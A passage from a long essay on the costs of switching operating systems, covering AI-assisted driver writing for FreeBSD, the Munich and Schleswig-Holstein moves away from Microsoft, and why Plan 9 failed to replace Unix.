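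Varankin began by asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to adapt the Linux driver to FreeBSD with LinuxKPI. The attempt ran into missing features, and the driver kept crashing the kernel. In a later message, Bjoern Zeeb, who works on FreeBSD's wireless support, described what was probably the main gap. Most of the Linux Wi-Fi drivers that FreeBSD has borrowed use one part of Linux's wireless code, while the Broadcom driver uses another, and LinuxKPI had perhaps half of what the Broadcom driver needed. Zeeb (2026) wrote in *porting bwfm from N/OBSD* that the rest "could boil down to three functions" or to a lot more.

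Varankin then had an AI agent called Pi write an 11-chapter specification of how the chip works. He had other models proofread it and had it checked against the Linux source code for errors. In a new project, an agent used the specification to write a driver for FreeBSD without LinuxKPI. The agent could compile each version and test it in a virtual machine, which took only a few seconds to restart after a crash. It also recorded its main decisions in a file so that later sessions would follow them.

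The finished driver could find networks and connect on both the 2.4 GHz and 5 GHz bands with WPA2 security, but it was unstable. In *Rebuilding brcmfmac Wi-Fi driver with the help of AI*, Varankin (2026) told FreeBSD's developers that it had known issues and he wasn't proposing it for inclusion. He also doubted that AI could yet write something reliable "in one go". When a reader asked about the Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer whose Broadcom chip connects differently, he and the agents had a version working about two weeks later. He called the code "a mess", and it needed a patched kernel.

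Some critics accused the project of licence laundering, which means using AI to rewrite GPL code so that the GPL no longer seems to apply. The accusation fails because Broadcom released the Linux driver under the ISC licence, not the GPL, as a participant pointed out in a Hacker News discussion with cryptonector. The ISC licence allows copying as long as the copyright notice stays, and Varankin's files keep Broadcom's notice. Another participant objected that the files also claim copyright for the new project's contributors, although purely AI-generated work may not qualify for copyright. The copyright claim has little practical effect here. Laundering would matter much more for a GPL driver, and it isn't clear how courts would treat a specification that one AI model wrote from GPL code and another model then followed.

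Another critic asked why Varankin hadn't simply ported the driver from OpenBSD, a close relative of FreeBSD that had had one for about a decade. According to Zeeb, at least three or four people had started such a port over the years, and all of them "went silent". This suggests that the port was harder or more tedious than the critic assumed. Linux's Broadcom drivers also support more modes, such as letting the computer act as a Wi-Fi access point, as adrian (2026) noted in *Re*, a reply to Varankin on the FreeBSD mailing list. Still, the agents might have finished sooner if they had started from the OpenBSD driver.

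### Later drivers and the rules for AI-written code

Schaller's scanner project shows what an agent can do without existing driver code to read. His first attempt with Claude got nowhere, and he gave up for months. He then had Claude run the manufacturer's Windows driver in a virtual machine and record all the data passing between the driver and the scanner. The new driver produced a recognisable scan within hours and nearly perfect ones within days, which he partly credits to improvements in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. He then discovered that someone else had meanwhile added support for the scanner to Linux's standard collection of scanner drivers.

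Graphics drivers are harder to test automatically, because someone usually has to look at the screen. Udinmwen (2026), in *An AI agent now checks its own driver code*, reports that Justin Schroeder solved this with a mirror that let an agent on an old MacBook watch its own screen through the webcam while it debugged an AMD graphics driver. The MacBook was running a version of Linux, according to Tom's Hardware's *Old MacBook uses a mirror, webcam, and AI agent*. Klotz (2026), in *Linux developers are using AI vibe coding*, reports that Linux developers have also used AI to clean up the driver for AMD's HD 2000 to HD 6000 graphics cards, the oldest of which date from 2007.

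AI makes drivers cheaper for the entrenched system as well as for its rivals. Rivals could still gain more, because they lack more drivers. If AI cut the cost of a Wi-Fi adapter's driver from $150,000 a year to $15,000, the maker would need 30,000 users to cover it instead of 300,000. A volunteer who owns the device has a reason to write the driver even if nobody else uses it.

However, someone has to maintain the driver, and Linux is currently more willing than FreeBSD to take on AI-written code. At a meeting in Prague on 8 October 2026, Linux maintainers dropped the requirement to label AI-assisted patches. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) quotes Torvalds calling rules against AI tools "UTTERLY STUPID" and saying that he expects contributors to understand what they are doing. According to an article quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux*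 (2026), maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but the contributor can now explain this in the accompanying message. Linux also uses AI to review code. Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) explains that several leading models check each patch, in the hope that they will catch one another's false claims.

FreeBSD's position on AI-generated code is less clear. Plura reported in *FreeBSD policy* that the project's core team had rejected such code because of concerns about licences. But in April 2026 Maste removed a passage about AI from *CONTRIBUTING.md*, the project's guidelines for contributors, because FreeBSD had "not yet established an AI submission policy". FreeBSD users are writing drivers with AI anyway. In the forum thread *Raspberry pi 5 status*, one user was getting Claude to write drivers for the computer's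 fan and temperature sensor, and planned to clean up the code and submit it. Another user there posted instructions for an experimental driver that people have to rebuild whenever they upgrade the kernel. If such drivers stay outside FreeBSD's source tree, many will stop working when their authors lose interest.

### What virtual machines and cloud servers change

A new system that runs only in virtual machines, as Ginux does, can avoid most of this work. Virtual machines commonly offer simulated devices that follow a standard called virtio. To save part of a file, the new system puts a request, such as "write these 4,096 bytes at block 900", in shared memory and notifies the host, the system running the virtual machine. The host then uses its own driver to write to the real disk, whatever model it is. With virtio drivers for a disk, a network connection and a text console, a new system can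 work as a basic server.

Cloud companies also have some of their own virtual devices. Amazon's newer servers, for example, use a network device that Amazon designed and disks that follow the usual standard for solid-state drives. A new system might therefore need one or two extra drivers for each cloud, which a small team can manage.

The host still needs drivers for all the physical hardware, and it often runs Linux. A new system can therefore attract cloud users without displacing Linux on the hosts. Customers who rent AI chips usually get direct access to the physical chip, so their own operating system needs the manufacturer's driver. *Stripping, Compiling, Linking, Then Somehow, Loading the Driver!* (June 2026) described a student's attempt to bring AMD's driver for this kind of computing to FreeBSD, in which the driver compiled and loaded but the kernel then crashed.

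## Skills, standards and the cost of migrating an organisation

Even a new system with enough programs and drivers must exchange web pages, e-mail and files with other computers, in formats its designers didn't choose. Pike (2000), in *Systems Software Research is Irrelevant*, estimated that 90% to 95% of the work on Plan 9 went "directly or indirectly" into meeting standards set by others.

### Standards, skills and new operating systems

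If outside standards take up 90% of a team's work, it spends nine hours on them for every hour on its own ideas, and at 95% it spends nineteen. Plan 9's designers had decided against compatibility with Unix, but their system still had to use the internet's protocols, display its text and run on ordinary PCs. Pike named 13 standards that a usable system had to support, and many of them kept changing, so the work never ended.

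His figure is a rough guess from a talk he called a polemic, and "indirectly" could cover a lot of work. But even if the true share was half as large, meeting standards took nearly as much effort as everything else in Plan 9.

Pike also blamed a narrowing of skills. Around 1980, he said, a computer science student would have used several very different operating systems. By 2000, new PhDs had often done all their technical work on Unix with the same few tools, and they expected those tools when they joined a laboratory. In his view, people who knew only Unix built more versions of it, and even designers with a new architecture began by writing a layer to imitate Unix.

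As evidence of decline, Pike showed a chart of the new operating systems presented between 1979 and 1999 at the Symposium on Operating Systems Principles, the field's main research conference, held every two years. The chart's scale goes up only to seven, so a couple of papers could change the curve noticeably, and the counts depend on what reviewers accepted as well as what people built. Pike thought the main cause was that a realistic system took too much work for most university departments, requiring many person-years and up to five years from design to final version.

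Bryan Cantrill, who worked as an engineer on Solaris, Sun's commercial Unix, agreed with most of this. But in *Whither systems research?* he denied that innovation requires a new operating system, since a new file system or debugger can be just as exciting. He advised researchers to do smaller projects on a current system, and offered the forthcoming open-source version of Solaris as one. Sun stood to gain from that advice, but it is also a sensible response to the burdens Pike described.

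In 2012, the computer scientist John Regehr saw the symptoms of a maturing field. He accepted that hardware and standards had made a new system much harder to build, and added that existing systems "already work pretty well", a reason Pike had left out. Android and Apple's iOS were both innovative, although their kernels came from Linux and BSD, which Pike would have found boring.

Gernot Heiser, whose group developed the security-focused kernel seL4, doesn't think existing systems work well enough. Heiser (2025) noted in *Don't forget the OS* the same decline in operating system papers that Pike had complained about, and asked how operating systems could be a solved problem when attackers still regularly break into them. He is right about the attacks, but it is harder to say whether they justify a new kernel. A safer system has to be worth the cost of moving to it, and that cost is large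 for an organisation with thousands of staff.

### Five kinds of switching cost

The earlier switching example combined retraining, file conversion and lost work in a single cost of 25. For an organisation, it helps to separate five costs, because some of them come back every year:

| Cost | Paid once | Recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning | Courses, and slower work after the move | Training for new staff who know only the entrenched system |
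| Converting data | Old mail, documents and templates | Files that outsiders send in the old format |
| Replacing in-house programs | Rewriting or adapting them | Maintaining the new versions |
| Running two systems | Setting up the second one | Support and licences for both until the last user moves |
| Risk of failure | Money spent on a project that the organisation abandons, and the cost of going back | Usually nothing |

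Converting data involves more than copying it. In *Erfahrungen und Herausforderungen bei Migrationen zu Nextcloud und Open-Xchange*, Dengler (2024) says his migration firm also analyses the current system, involves the users, and works out how the old system's concepts correspond to the new one's. A shared calendar, for instance, may have permissions that the new program handles differently.

The cost of running two systems can stay high even when nearly everyone has moved. Suppose supporting an operating system costs a city €1 million a year for specialists and tools, plus €100 a year for each PC. With 10,000 PCs on one system, the city pays €2 million a year. If it moves 9,000 of them but the other 1,000 need a program that runs only on the old system, it must support both systems and pay €3 million. It can save the extra million by moving the last 1,000 PCs or by moving the 9,000 back.

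### Munich's move to Linux and back

Munich's city council voted on 16 June 2004 to move its office computers to open-source software, after a study by the consulting firm Unilog. Interoperable Europe's *LiMux IT evolution* explains that the city's suppliers had to cooperate because many of its applications needed adapting or redeveloping. The rollout of LiMux, the city's own version of Linux, began in 2006. It reached 12,000 PCs by the end of 2012, meeting the project's main goal, and later 14,000.

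Munich's LiMux project had cost €23 million by August 2013, compared with an estimated €34 million for upgrading to Windows 7 and a newer Microsoft Office, according to the company behind Ubuntu, the Linux distribution LiMux was based on. The company had an obvious interest in a success story, and the €34 million is an estimate for an upgrade the city never made.

A minority of the city's computers stayed on Windows throughout. In November 2017 the council voted to put Windows 10 on all 29,000 desktops, with the Social Democrats and conservatives in favour and the Greens and liberals among those against. Silicon UK's *Munich Approves €49.3m Windows 10 Migration Plan* reported that the desktops would cost €49.3 million of an €89 million overhaul of the city's computing. The rollout would run from 2020 to around the end of 2022, and LiMux would need support until then. The move to Linux had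 taken about eight years from the decision, and the return was planned to take another five.

Munich's plan to switch to Windows 10 didn't include Microsoft Office. The council was asked to approve only a trial of 6,000 copies of Office, and *Windows 10 switchover will cost Linux champion Munich 50m* cites a report that adding it for everyone could raise the total cost above €100 million.

People still disagree about why the city went back. Softpedia mentions trouble with printing, viewing and editing documents, and supporters of Windows cited incompatibilities between the two systems, according to CIO Dive. In the two-system example, a city in this position saves the same amount whichever system it drops, so even people with no objection to Linux could reasonably have wanted a single system.

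The consulting firm Accenture studied Munich's computing in 2016 and found that the most important problems were organisational, according to The Register's *Munich council* (2017). Accenture was a Microsoft partner, which makes this finding more credible, since a biased study would probably have blamed Linux. Accenture also pointed to the need for applications that run on any system, such as web applications. Until those were ready, users were to have a choice between Windows and Linux, according to Neowin's *Munich authorities considering a return to Windows after a decade on Linux*. The council instead chose Windows for everyone.

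Karl-Heinz Schneider, who ran the city's IT service, called the return a political decision and said Linux was working well. He was defending his own department's work, but the politics had clearly changed. Linux Magazine's *Munich Plans to Ditch Linux and Go Back to Windows* describes Dieter Reiter, the new mayor, as friendly to Microsoft, which opened a new headquarters in Munich in 2016. Even It's FOSS's *Munich Is Ditching Linux For Purely Political Reasons*, a blog post that strongly opposes the return, treats a deal over the headquarters as an unconfirmed rumour.

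Matthias Kirschner of the Free Software Foundation Europe told The Register that nobody had studied whether staff were unhappy with LiMux itself, the migration or poor support, and that he knew of no comparison with cities that used Windows. Without such a comparison, complaints about printing are weak evidence against Linux. In 2020 Munich's new governing coalition promised to favour open-source software again.

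### Schleswig-Holstein's move away from Microsoft

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is attempting a larger change in a different order. According to The DropTimes' *Schleswig-Holstein Advances Open-Source Migration Across State IT*, the state parliament backed open-source software in 2020, and the cabinet set out six projects for about 30,000 workplaces in April 2024. The projects cover office software, e-mail and file sharing, the operating system, the directory of user accounts, specialist programs and telephones.

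The state began with office software and e-mail. LibreOffice and the mail program Thunderbird run on both Windows and Linux, so staff can learn them on a familiar system and keep them when the system changes. By autumn 2026 the main steps had reached this point:

| Step | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Office to LibreOffice | Standard from April 2024 | Almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration by late 2025 |
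| Microsoft Exchange and Outlook to Open-Xchange and Thunderbird | April to October 2025 | About 41,500 mailboxes |
| Removal of OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program | October 2025 | 55 licences allowed until the end of 2026 |
| Windows to Linux | Began in August 2026 | Just over 200 staff by September |

The migration in the last row is far behind an early plan. Windows Central's *Linux replaces Windows in one German state's bid for software independence* reported that about 25,000 PCs would be running Linux by 2026. Dirk Schrödter, the minister in charge, announced the first replacements in a post on 14 August, writing that they had started "last Monday" (Schrödter, 2026). heise online (2026) reported that over 200 staff had moved, all in the State Chancellery in Kiel.

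The State Chancellery was probably one of the easiest places to start. In *Der offene Norden* (Tonekaboni and Wölbert, 2025), Schrödter says that most ministries present few technical problems because they mainly do general office work. Two hundred people are less than 1% of the 30,000 workplaces, and the migration may be larger still. *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (Niemeyer, 2026) gives a figure of 60,000 computers, which may include second devices or staff whom the lower figure leaves out.

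Schleswig-Holstein's e-mail migration went quickly, but the state copied every old calendar entry to spare staff from sorting through them, and this created work for engineers. By mid-September 2025 it had moved more than 29,000 accounts and 9 million entries, many with attachments, and expected to move nearly 14 million entries in total. The way the new database divided up this data was too slow. According to the minister's letter to parliament, Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein's *Migration der Landesverwaltung auf Open-Xchange* (2025), scheduling a meeting sometimes caused unacceptable delays. Engineers reorganised the database over four evenings, and the state postponed the moves planned for two days, including some for the police. Staff could still send mail through Thunderbird.

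DigitalHub.SH's *OpenSource am Arbeitsplatz* counts 2,000 reported incidents in the e-mail migration, or about one for every 21 mailboxes. This rate may understate how many people had problems, because one incident can affect thousands of people and some won't have reported their problems.

Specialist programs have been harder to deal with. When a case worker answers an application, for example, the program may fill in a letter from the applicant's record and open it in Word. Some of these programs already had a LibreOffice connection that the state only needed to turn on, but for others the supplier has to write one. Links to Microsoft Office were the main reason that about 20% of workplaces outside the tax administration still needed it in late 2025. Staff had also built their own tools with Excel macros and Access databases. The state's chief information officer, Sven Thomsen, said the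 macros couldn't be saved but should have been removed anyway, and that the state would rebuild the databases on other software.

The replacement for OneNote lacked some functions people had used. The government said in its answer to a parliamentary question (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, *Ersatz von Microsoft OneNote durch die Nextcloud-Anwendung „Kollektive*, 2025) that it never intended to reproduce Microsoft's programs exactly. It allowed 55 licences to continue until the end of 2026, 45 of them for police offices.

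By early 2025 the state had held 250 courses for 12 to 15 people each, enough for about one employee in ten. The public-sector union Verdi told Tonekaboni and Wölbert that there were far too few places and that staff with problems often got only a link to a video. Staff in some offices were keeping two versions of the same tables because they couldn't yet give up Excel. Kianusch Stender, an opposition politician, later said that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with the new programs. He gave no count, and the government's 80% figure doesn't contradict him because it refers to converted workplaces. In October 2026, ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reported that 49% of state employees rated the switch positively. Hardly any of them had used Linux at work, so they were mostly rating the office and e-mail programs.

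The reasons for the move are mainly political. Schrödter, a conservative, wants the state to be less dependent on American companies and law, and says that saving money is secondary. Political backing also solves part of the coordination problem, since a cabinet can order all its ministries to move together. Schrödter returns documents sent to him in Microsoft's formats. But Schleswig-Holstein shares some specialist programs with other German states, and he can't give orders to those states or to the companies that write the programs.

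### What the cost figures include

Silicon UK's breakdown of Munich's return is the most detailed of the published figures. It lists the following items as additional costs, but together they come to €89.2 million, so they are almost certainly the parts of the €89 million overhaul:

| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, consultants and internal IT services | €51.4 million | 58% |
| Software licences | €29.9 million | 34% |
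| Hardware | €4.8 million | 5% |
| Testing and retraining | €3.1 million | 3% |

Most of the money was for labour, and formal retraining was a tiny part of it. The time ordinary employees would lose getting used to Windows isn't included.

The cost per PC was similar in both directions. LiMux cost about €1,600 for each of its 14,000 PCs, and the Windows plan about €1,700 for each of 29,000. The comparison is rough because the LiMux total includes office software and the Windows total doesn't. Still, it suggests that much of the cost came from switching itself, whichever system the city was moving to.

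Schleswig-Holstein's figures are much lower. In early 2025 Schrödter put the cost of changing office software at €6.5 million over ten years, or about €22 per workplace per year. Later that year, heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft* reported that for 2026 his ministry forecast a one-off investment of €9 million and savings of more than €15 million in licence fees. At that rate, the savings would cover the investment in about seven months.

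That calculation leaves out several costs. The €9 million covers only one year of a project that began earlier and has years to go. Open-source software also needs continuing work, and in a presentation Schrödter himself says that money has to move from licences to development and maintenance, so the state won't keep the whole €15 million. Lost staff time could matter even more. If each of 30,000 employees lost ten hours to the change, and an hour of work cost €50, the loss would be

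30,000 × 10 × €50 = €15 million,

which is a full year's savings on licences. Nobody seems to have measured the real number of hours. At two hours each the loss would be minor, and at forty it would take four years of savings to cover it.

The forecast also doesn't include failed projects. Dataport, the public IT company that Schleswig-Holstein owns with other states, began developing an open-source workplace called Phoenix in 2019. It had cost more than €140 million by 2024, when it was judged not to be economically viable, according to the auditors' summary *Jahresbericht 2026 Kurzfassungen* (2026). Some of the work survives in openDesk, a package of open-source office programs that run in a browser. But €140 million is more than nine years of the licence savings that Schleswig-Holstein expects, although other states shared the cost.

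Waiting can make a later move more expensive, because suppliers add services that customers come to rely on. A study published by Stadt Zürich (2026) concluded that openDesk couldn't quickly replace Microsoft 365 in the city. Zurich's licences cover office programs and the tools that manage its computers and phones, and openDesk has no equivalent for the management tools.

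## Why Plan 9 did not replace Unix

A Unix user who moved to Plan 9 in the 1990s faced most of the obstacles described so far, including missing programs, missing drivers and new habits to learn. For years, AT&T also let hardly anyone have the system, a problem that had little to do with Unix.

### Releases, prices and licences

Pike and Thompson were discussing a system held together by one protocol as early as 1984, according to MIT, and ordered the hardware for it at the start of 1989. The designers presented the result in London in July 1990, in a paper by Pike, Presotto and colleagues (1990), *Designing Plan 9*. Torvalds released Linux about 14 months later, so Plan 9 was the older system. But it took much longer to reach the public:

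| Year | Plan 9 | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | In use inside Bell Labs | First release, free with source code |
| 1992 | First edition, for universities | Moves to the GPL |
| 1994 | No new edition | Version 1.0 |
| 1995 | Second edition, $350 | Free to copy, and on sale cheaply on CD |
| 2000 | Third edition, free with source code, but under a disputed licence | Already has millions of users |
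| 2002 | Fourth edition, under an approved open-source licence | Gains private name spaces |
| 2014 | Also available under the GPL | Runs most web servers and phones |
| 2021 | All four editions under the MIT licence | |

The first two editions of Plan 9 were never open source, and very few people had them (Sorace, 2021, *Transfer of Plan 9 to the Plan 9 Foundation*). Harcourt Brace, a book publisher, distributed the second edition, which AT&T aimed mainly at makers of embedded systems, the computers inside other products. Ritchie said the developers didn't expect to do "much displacement" of established systems. By early 1996 AT&T had put Plan 9 aside in favour of Inferno, a related system meant to compete with Java.

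Accounts differ on whether the $350 licence included source code. *Why some dead OSes still matter* (Mirtchovski and Ionkov, 2007) calls the price prohibitive and says it bought only compiled programs. Pike, writing as rob (2023) on a Unix history mailing list, recalled that the CDs held the full source code. He is more likely to be right, since he helped make them. Either way, a buyer in 1995 couldn't legally pass on an improved copy.

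The 2000 licence allowed that, but it required users to protect Lucent, which then owned Bell Labs, against the cost of future lawsuits. Richard Stallman, founder of the Free Software Foundation, objected to the terms, and Lucent replaced the licence two years later. The current MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code if they keep the copyright notice.

Bell Labs stopped working on Plan 9 in the 2010s, but volunteers still develop it. The Plan 9 Foundation recommends a version called 9legacy, whose latest preview came out on 29 November 2026. A separate group started the 9front fork in 2011 and has added drivers for Wi-Fi, USB and sound. In 2007, Mirtchovski and Ionkov estimated that the whole community had several hundred users and that hardly anyone new was joining.

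### Was the improvement big enough?

Eric Raymond, a programmer who writes about open-source software, gave the best-known explanation in a 2003 book on Unix. He considered poor marketing, thin documentation and confusion over licences, but pointed out that Unix had overcome all of these in its early years. He concluded that Plan 9 wasn't a compelling enough improvement on Unix, and that the main obstacle to a better system is "an existing codebase that is just good enough".

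Raymond was too quick to dismiss Plan 9's licence as a reason it did not replace Unix. Universities in the 1970s could get Unix and its source code for a small fee, and no comparable system was free. In 1995 a student could get Linux for free, so charging a fee hurt Plan 9 more than it had hurt Unix.

He was on firmer ground about the size of the improvement. Some of Plan 9's best parts didn't require Plan 9. Collyer (2003), in *Why the Plan 9 Distributed System Matters*, made the case for switching after living on the system almost exclusively since 1995. One of his examples was e-mail. Plan 9's mail software had about 23,500 lines of code, while sendmail, the usual choice on Unix, had about 80,000 and a long record of security holes. But by 2003 a Unix administrator who was tired of sendmail could install Postfix, a safer mail program, in an afternoon. Collyer also praised the text editor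 sam, and noted that it already ran on Unix and Windows. (He had planned a book, but was told by a publisher that it had no audience.)

Even Mirtchovski and Ionkov, who used Plan 9's ideas in their work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, wrote that it was not a great operating system. They thought other systems of the period, such as Amoeba, made bolder advances. Most of those systems died out too, so Plan 9's failure doesn't need an explanation specific to Plan 9.

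DeVault (2022) wrote in *In praise of Plan 9* that the system failed because Unix was "simply too big and too entrenched" when Plan 9 arrived. He disagrees with Raymond less than it seems. In the earlier switching example, the user would gain 30 from the new system but lose 65 by moving. Raymond would say that 30 is too little and DeVault that 65 is too much, and the user's behaviour could not show which of them was right.

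### A research system that was hard to get

Pike rejects the idea that Plan 9 failed. He calls it "a huge success" as a research system, because people still discuss its ideas thirty years later. Its builders hoped it might sell, but selling it was never their main aim. He blames its failure as a product on existing systems that were good enough, a preference for personal workstations, and AT&T's lawyers, who wouldn't consider open source realistically. He describes "a multiyear fight that never ended, only fizzled into stalemate".

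The release history supports his claims about the lawyers and the lack of commercial effort. But a research project can become a standard if other people are free to adopt it. Unix also began as a research system, and UTF-8, which came from the same laboratory, spread widely without a sales department.

The preference for workstations was a separate cause that had little to do with lock-in. Plan 9 worked best when a whole office shared a file server over a fast network. In *Russ Cox*, an interview about the tools he uses, Cox says he most misses being able to sit down at any computer and find all his work there. He adds that this depended on good, fast connections to the server. A hobbyist in 1995 had one PC and a modem. Plan 9 could run on a single PC, but it lost much of its advantage over Linux there. Cheap disks and slow home connections would have hurt Plan 9 even if Unix had never existed.

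### What users already knew

In the same mailing-list discussion, Larry McVoy, an experienced Unix kernel programmer, argued that Plan 9's designers had thrown away what people knew. He said that "different" is a much higher barrier than "extend", and that anyone who wants an installed base to switch must make the change easy and the gain noticeable. He wrote that "Plan 9 sounded cool to me but Linux was easy," and also mentioned Plan 9's initial lack of source code and how far Linux had already come.

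In an argument with McVoy, Dan Cross asked how anyone could innovate by only refining what already existed. McVoy answered that he objected only to new things that made people's existing knowledge useless. Cross accepted that Plan 9 took some study to appreciate and that many people never studied it enough to do so.

Mirtchovski and Ionkov give some evidence for McVoy's argument. They found that new students picked up Plan 9 quickly, while those who disliked it tended to know another free system already. If Plan 9 were inherently hard to learn, the beginners should have struggled too. But this is the impression of two enthusiasts, who also thought undergraduates cared too much about flashy graphics.

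McVoy was close to an ideal customer for Plan 9. He could program a kernel, was curious about new designs, and found Plan 9 attractive. If even he wouldn't switch to it, people with no technical interest in operating systems were unlikely to.

### The missing web browser

McVoy's reasons for avoiding Plan 9 did not apply to Russ Cox, who worked on it for about a decade and used it every day. He had nothing to relearn, and by 2002 the system was free. He still left around then because, he says, the internet was here to stay and Plan 9 "had no hope of keeping up with web browsers". Porting Mozilla, the main open-source browser, was far too much work.

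Cox's departure is the clearest evidence that a lack of applications held Plan 9 back, because the other explanations don't apply to him. He was an expert who preferred the system, but he left because it lacked a program he needed. His departure also illustrates an indirect network effect. Mozilla's developers kept their browser running on Linux because Linux had users, while Plan 9's few hundred users had to do that work themselves each time the web changed.

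The lack of a web browser can't explain why people avoided Plan 9 in its early years. When the first edition came out in 1992, there were only a few websites, and ordinary users didn't need a browser. Something else kept people away at first, and the lack of a browser later made it harder for Plan 9 to recover.

Plan 9's ANSI/POSIX Environment (APE) let programmers compile Unix source code for Plan 9. When a program requested a socket, for example, APE's version of the function opened the right files in /net. APE was useful for text-based programs that followed the standard. But file permissions worked differently, and some functions, such as the one that confines a program to part of the file tree, did nothing useful.

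Browsers needed far more than the POSIX support provided by APE, Plan 9's compatibility environment. Mozilla was written mostly in C++, while Plan 9's compilers were for C. On Unix, Mozilla also drew its windows through X, the standard Unix graphics system, which Plan 9 deliberately left out. Nor could APE run compiled Linux programs. It therefore helped people who already wanted Plan 9 to bring over a few tools, but did little for someone deciding whether to switch.

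In *One way forward*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, the journalist Liam Proven (2024) said that Plan 9 offered a simpler way to do what people now do with containers and virtual machines, but "wasn't compatible enough to replace its ancestor", Unix. He thinks existing technology can now fix this incompatibility.

Proven is probably right about the technology. Plan 9 enthusiasts have since written a layer that runs some compiled Linux programs, and 9front can run a whole Linux system, including a browser, in a virtual machine. Neither brought a rush of new users. This suggests that most people are no longer waiting for compatibility, because anyone who already has Linux needs a reason to run it inside another system. It doesn't refute Proven's argument, though, since both options arrived long after Linux had won.

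### What a free licence in 1992 could have changed

A free Plan 9 from the creators of Unix would have attracted attention in early 1992, because the competition was so weak. Linux was a few months old and couldn't yet connect to the internet. The other candidate for a free Unix on PCs, a version of BSD from Berkeley, was only just appearing, and an AT&T subsidiary soon sued over BSD code in a case that lasted until 1994. Torvalds later said that he probably wouldn't have written Linux if the free BSD had been available when he started.

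Plan 9 would also have gained volunteers, who might have written the drivers and ported the browser while both were still small jobs. Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, came out in 1993 and was tiny compared with Mozilla. Volunteers who had kept up with browsers from the beginning would have had a much easier task than Cox did in 2002.

Lucent gave Plan 9 away in 2000, when Linux already had millions of users. In Arthur's model, help that would decide a contest at the start may achieve nothing once a rival is far ahead. The fact that Plan 9 had only a few hundred users in 2007 is therefore almost no evidence of what giving it away in 1992 would have done.

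Still, Linux already had an advantage over Plan 9 in 1992. The volunteers who built Linux mostly wanted a Unix they could run at home, and Linux could use the GNU tools and many other Unix programs almost immediately. BSD could use them too, was more mature, and was free of its legal trouble by 1994, yet it became far less widely used than Linux. If BSD couldn't catch up even with those advantages, a good licence alone wouldn't have been enough for Plan 9.

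A free release in 1992 would probably have given Plan 9 tens of thousands of users and a working browser for some years. Plan 9 would probably still not have displaced Unix. Its chance of doing so was never large, but it was much larger in 1992 than in 2000.

### Does "worse is better" explain it?

People often explain the success of Unix with the phrase "worse is better", from an essay that the Lisp programmer Richard Gabriel published in 1991. Gabriel compared two styles of design. In one, which he associated with MIT, the designer gets the interface right even if that complicates the code behind it. In the other, which he associated with Bell Labs in New Jersey, the designer keeps the code simple even if that makes the interface somewhat awkward.

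Gabriel's example was a system call interrupted halfway. In the MIT style, the system saved its place and resumed the call without involving the program, which is hard to implement. Unix returned an error, and each program had to try again. Gabriel thought the Unix style would win because a simple system is easy to move to new machines and so spreads quickly. Its users get used to its faults, and programmers then improve it until it is nearly as good as a system built in the MIT style.

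Plan 9 doesn't fit the first half of this theory. It came from the same building in New Jersey as Unix and was the simpler system, so it should have beaten Unix if simple code were the deciding factor. Mirtchovski and Ionkov counted about 110,000 lines in its PC kernel, excluding hardware drivers, and DeVault could build the entire system from source in about five minutes on a 12-year-old laptop.

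The second half of Gabriel's theory fits well, because Unix had already spread, its users had got used to its faults, and programmers were steadily repairing them. But that advantage comes from arriving first, regardless of which system is simpler, so the theory amounts to path dependence.

Another way to rescue the theory is to say that Plan 9 was too incomplete. Unix also left out a great deal in the 1970s, but users did not yet expect a computer to show web pages or work with any of a thousand graphics cards. By 2000 they did, so a design that kept to 110,000 lines by leaving things out could succeed in 1975 and fail in 2000.

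### How Unix took over Plan 9's ideas

Linux programmers could copy the parts of Plan 9 they liked without adopting the whole system, and over thirty years they copied a lot. How well each part worked on Linux depended on how much it needed the rest of Plan 9.

Unix could adopt UTF-8 without the rest of Plan 9. Even so, the change took about a decade, and in 2003 Raymond still described the free Unix systems as moving towards it. Microsoft had already committed Windows to a 16-bit encoding, which it still uses internally, although Windows programs now routinely read and write UTF-8.

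The /proc directory, which presents running programs as files, came partly from Unix. The laboratory's Eighth Edition of Unix had one in the mid-1980s, several years before Plan 9, with a single file for each process. Plan 9 gave each process a directory of mostly readable text files, and Linux adopted a similar arrangement in 1992. Collyer complained that Linux was imitating Plan 9 "poorly". On Plan 9, a user can stop a program by writing "stop" to its control file, and can do the same to a program on another computer after importing that computer's /proc. Linux's /proc is mainly for reading, and users still need a separate system call to stop a program, which works only on the local machine.

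When a Plan 9 program starts another, the rfork call lets it choose what the two will share, such as memory or open files. Raymond traces both FreeBSD's rfork and Linux's clone to this call. Linux uses clone to create threads, so nearly every large Linux program depends on a version of a Plan 9 call.

9P has been part of the Linux kernel since 2005. Ionkov was one of the developers responsible for it, and he and Mirtchovski argued that only the protocol needed to be ported, not the whole operating system. At Los Alamos they used it to start jobs on large clusters and to control virtual machines. Today its most common use is sharing folders between a virtual machine and its host. Microsoft uses it in the Windows Subsystem for Linux, where Linux programs access files on the Windows disk through 9P by default.

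### What name spaces lost on Linux

Linux gained private name spaces in 2002, but for a long time only the administrator could use them. The reason lies in an old Unix feature. Certain programs run with the administrator's rights no matter who starts them. One is su, which lets a user who knows the administrator's password take over that account. If Linux had let everyone rearrange their own name space as Plan 9 does, an attacker could have done this:

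1. Create a private name space, and put a false password file where the real one should be.
2. Run su, which starts with the administrator's rights.
3. Type the password from the false file, which su accepts.
4. Take control of the whole machine.

The attack doesn't work on Plan 9, which has no all-powerful administrator and no programs that gain extra rights when somebody runs them. Its designers removed the feature that made private name spaces dangerous, but Linux's developers couldn't do that without breaking existing software.

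Linux developers worked around the problem in 2013 by adding a second kind of name space, for user accounts. Inside one, an ordinary user appears to be the administrator but has power only over things that belong to that name space. But this also lets any user reach parts of the kernel that only administrators could reach before, and attackers have found bugs there. Ubuntu has restricted the feature by default since 2024.

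Linux also needed more kinds of name space than Plan 9. On Plan 9, one kind covers nearly everything because nearly everything is a file. A Linux network connection isn't a file, so a private file tree doesn't give a program a private network. Linux's developers eventually added separate kinds for networks, process numbers, machine names and other resources, and Linux now has eight kinds.

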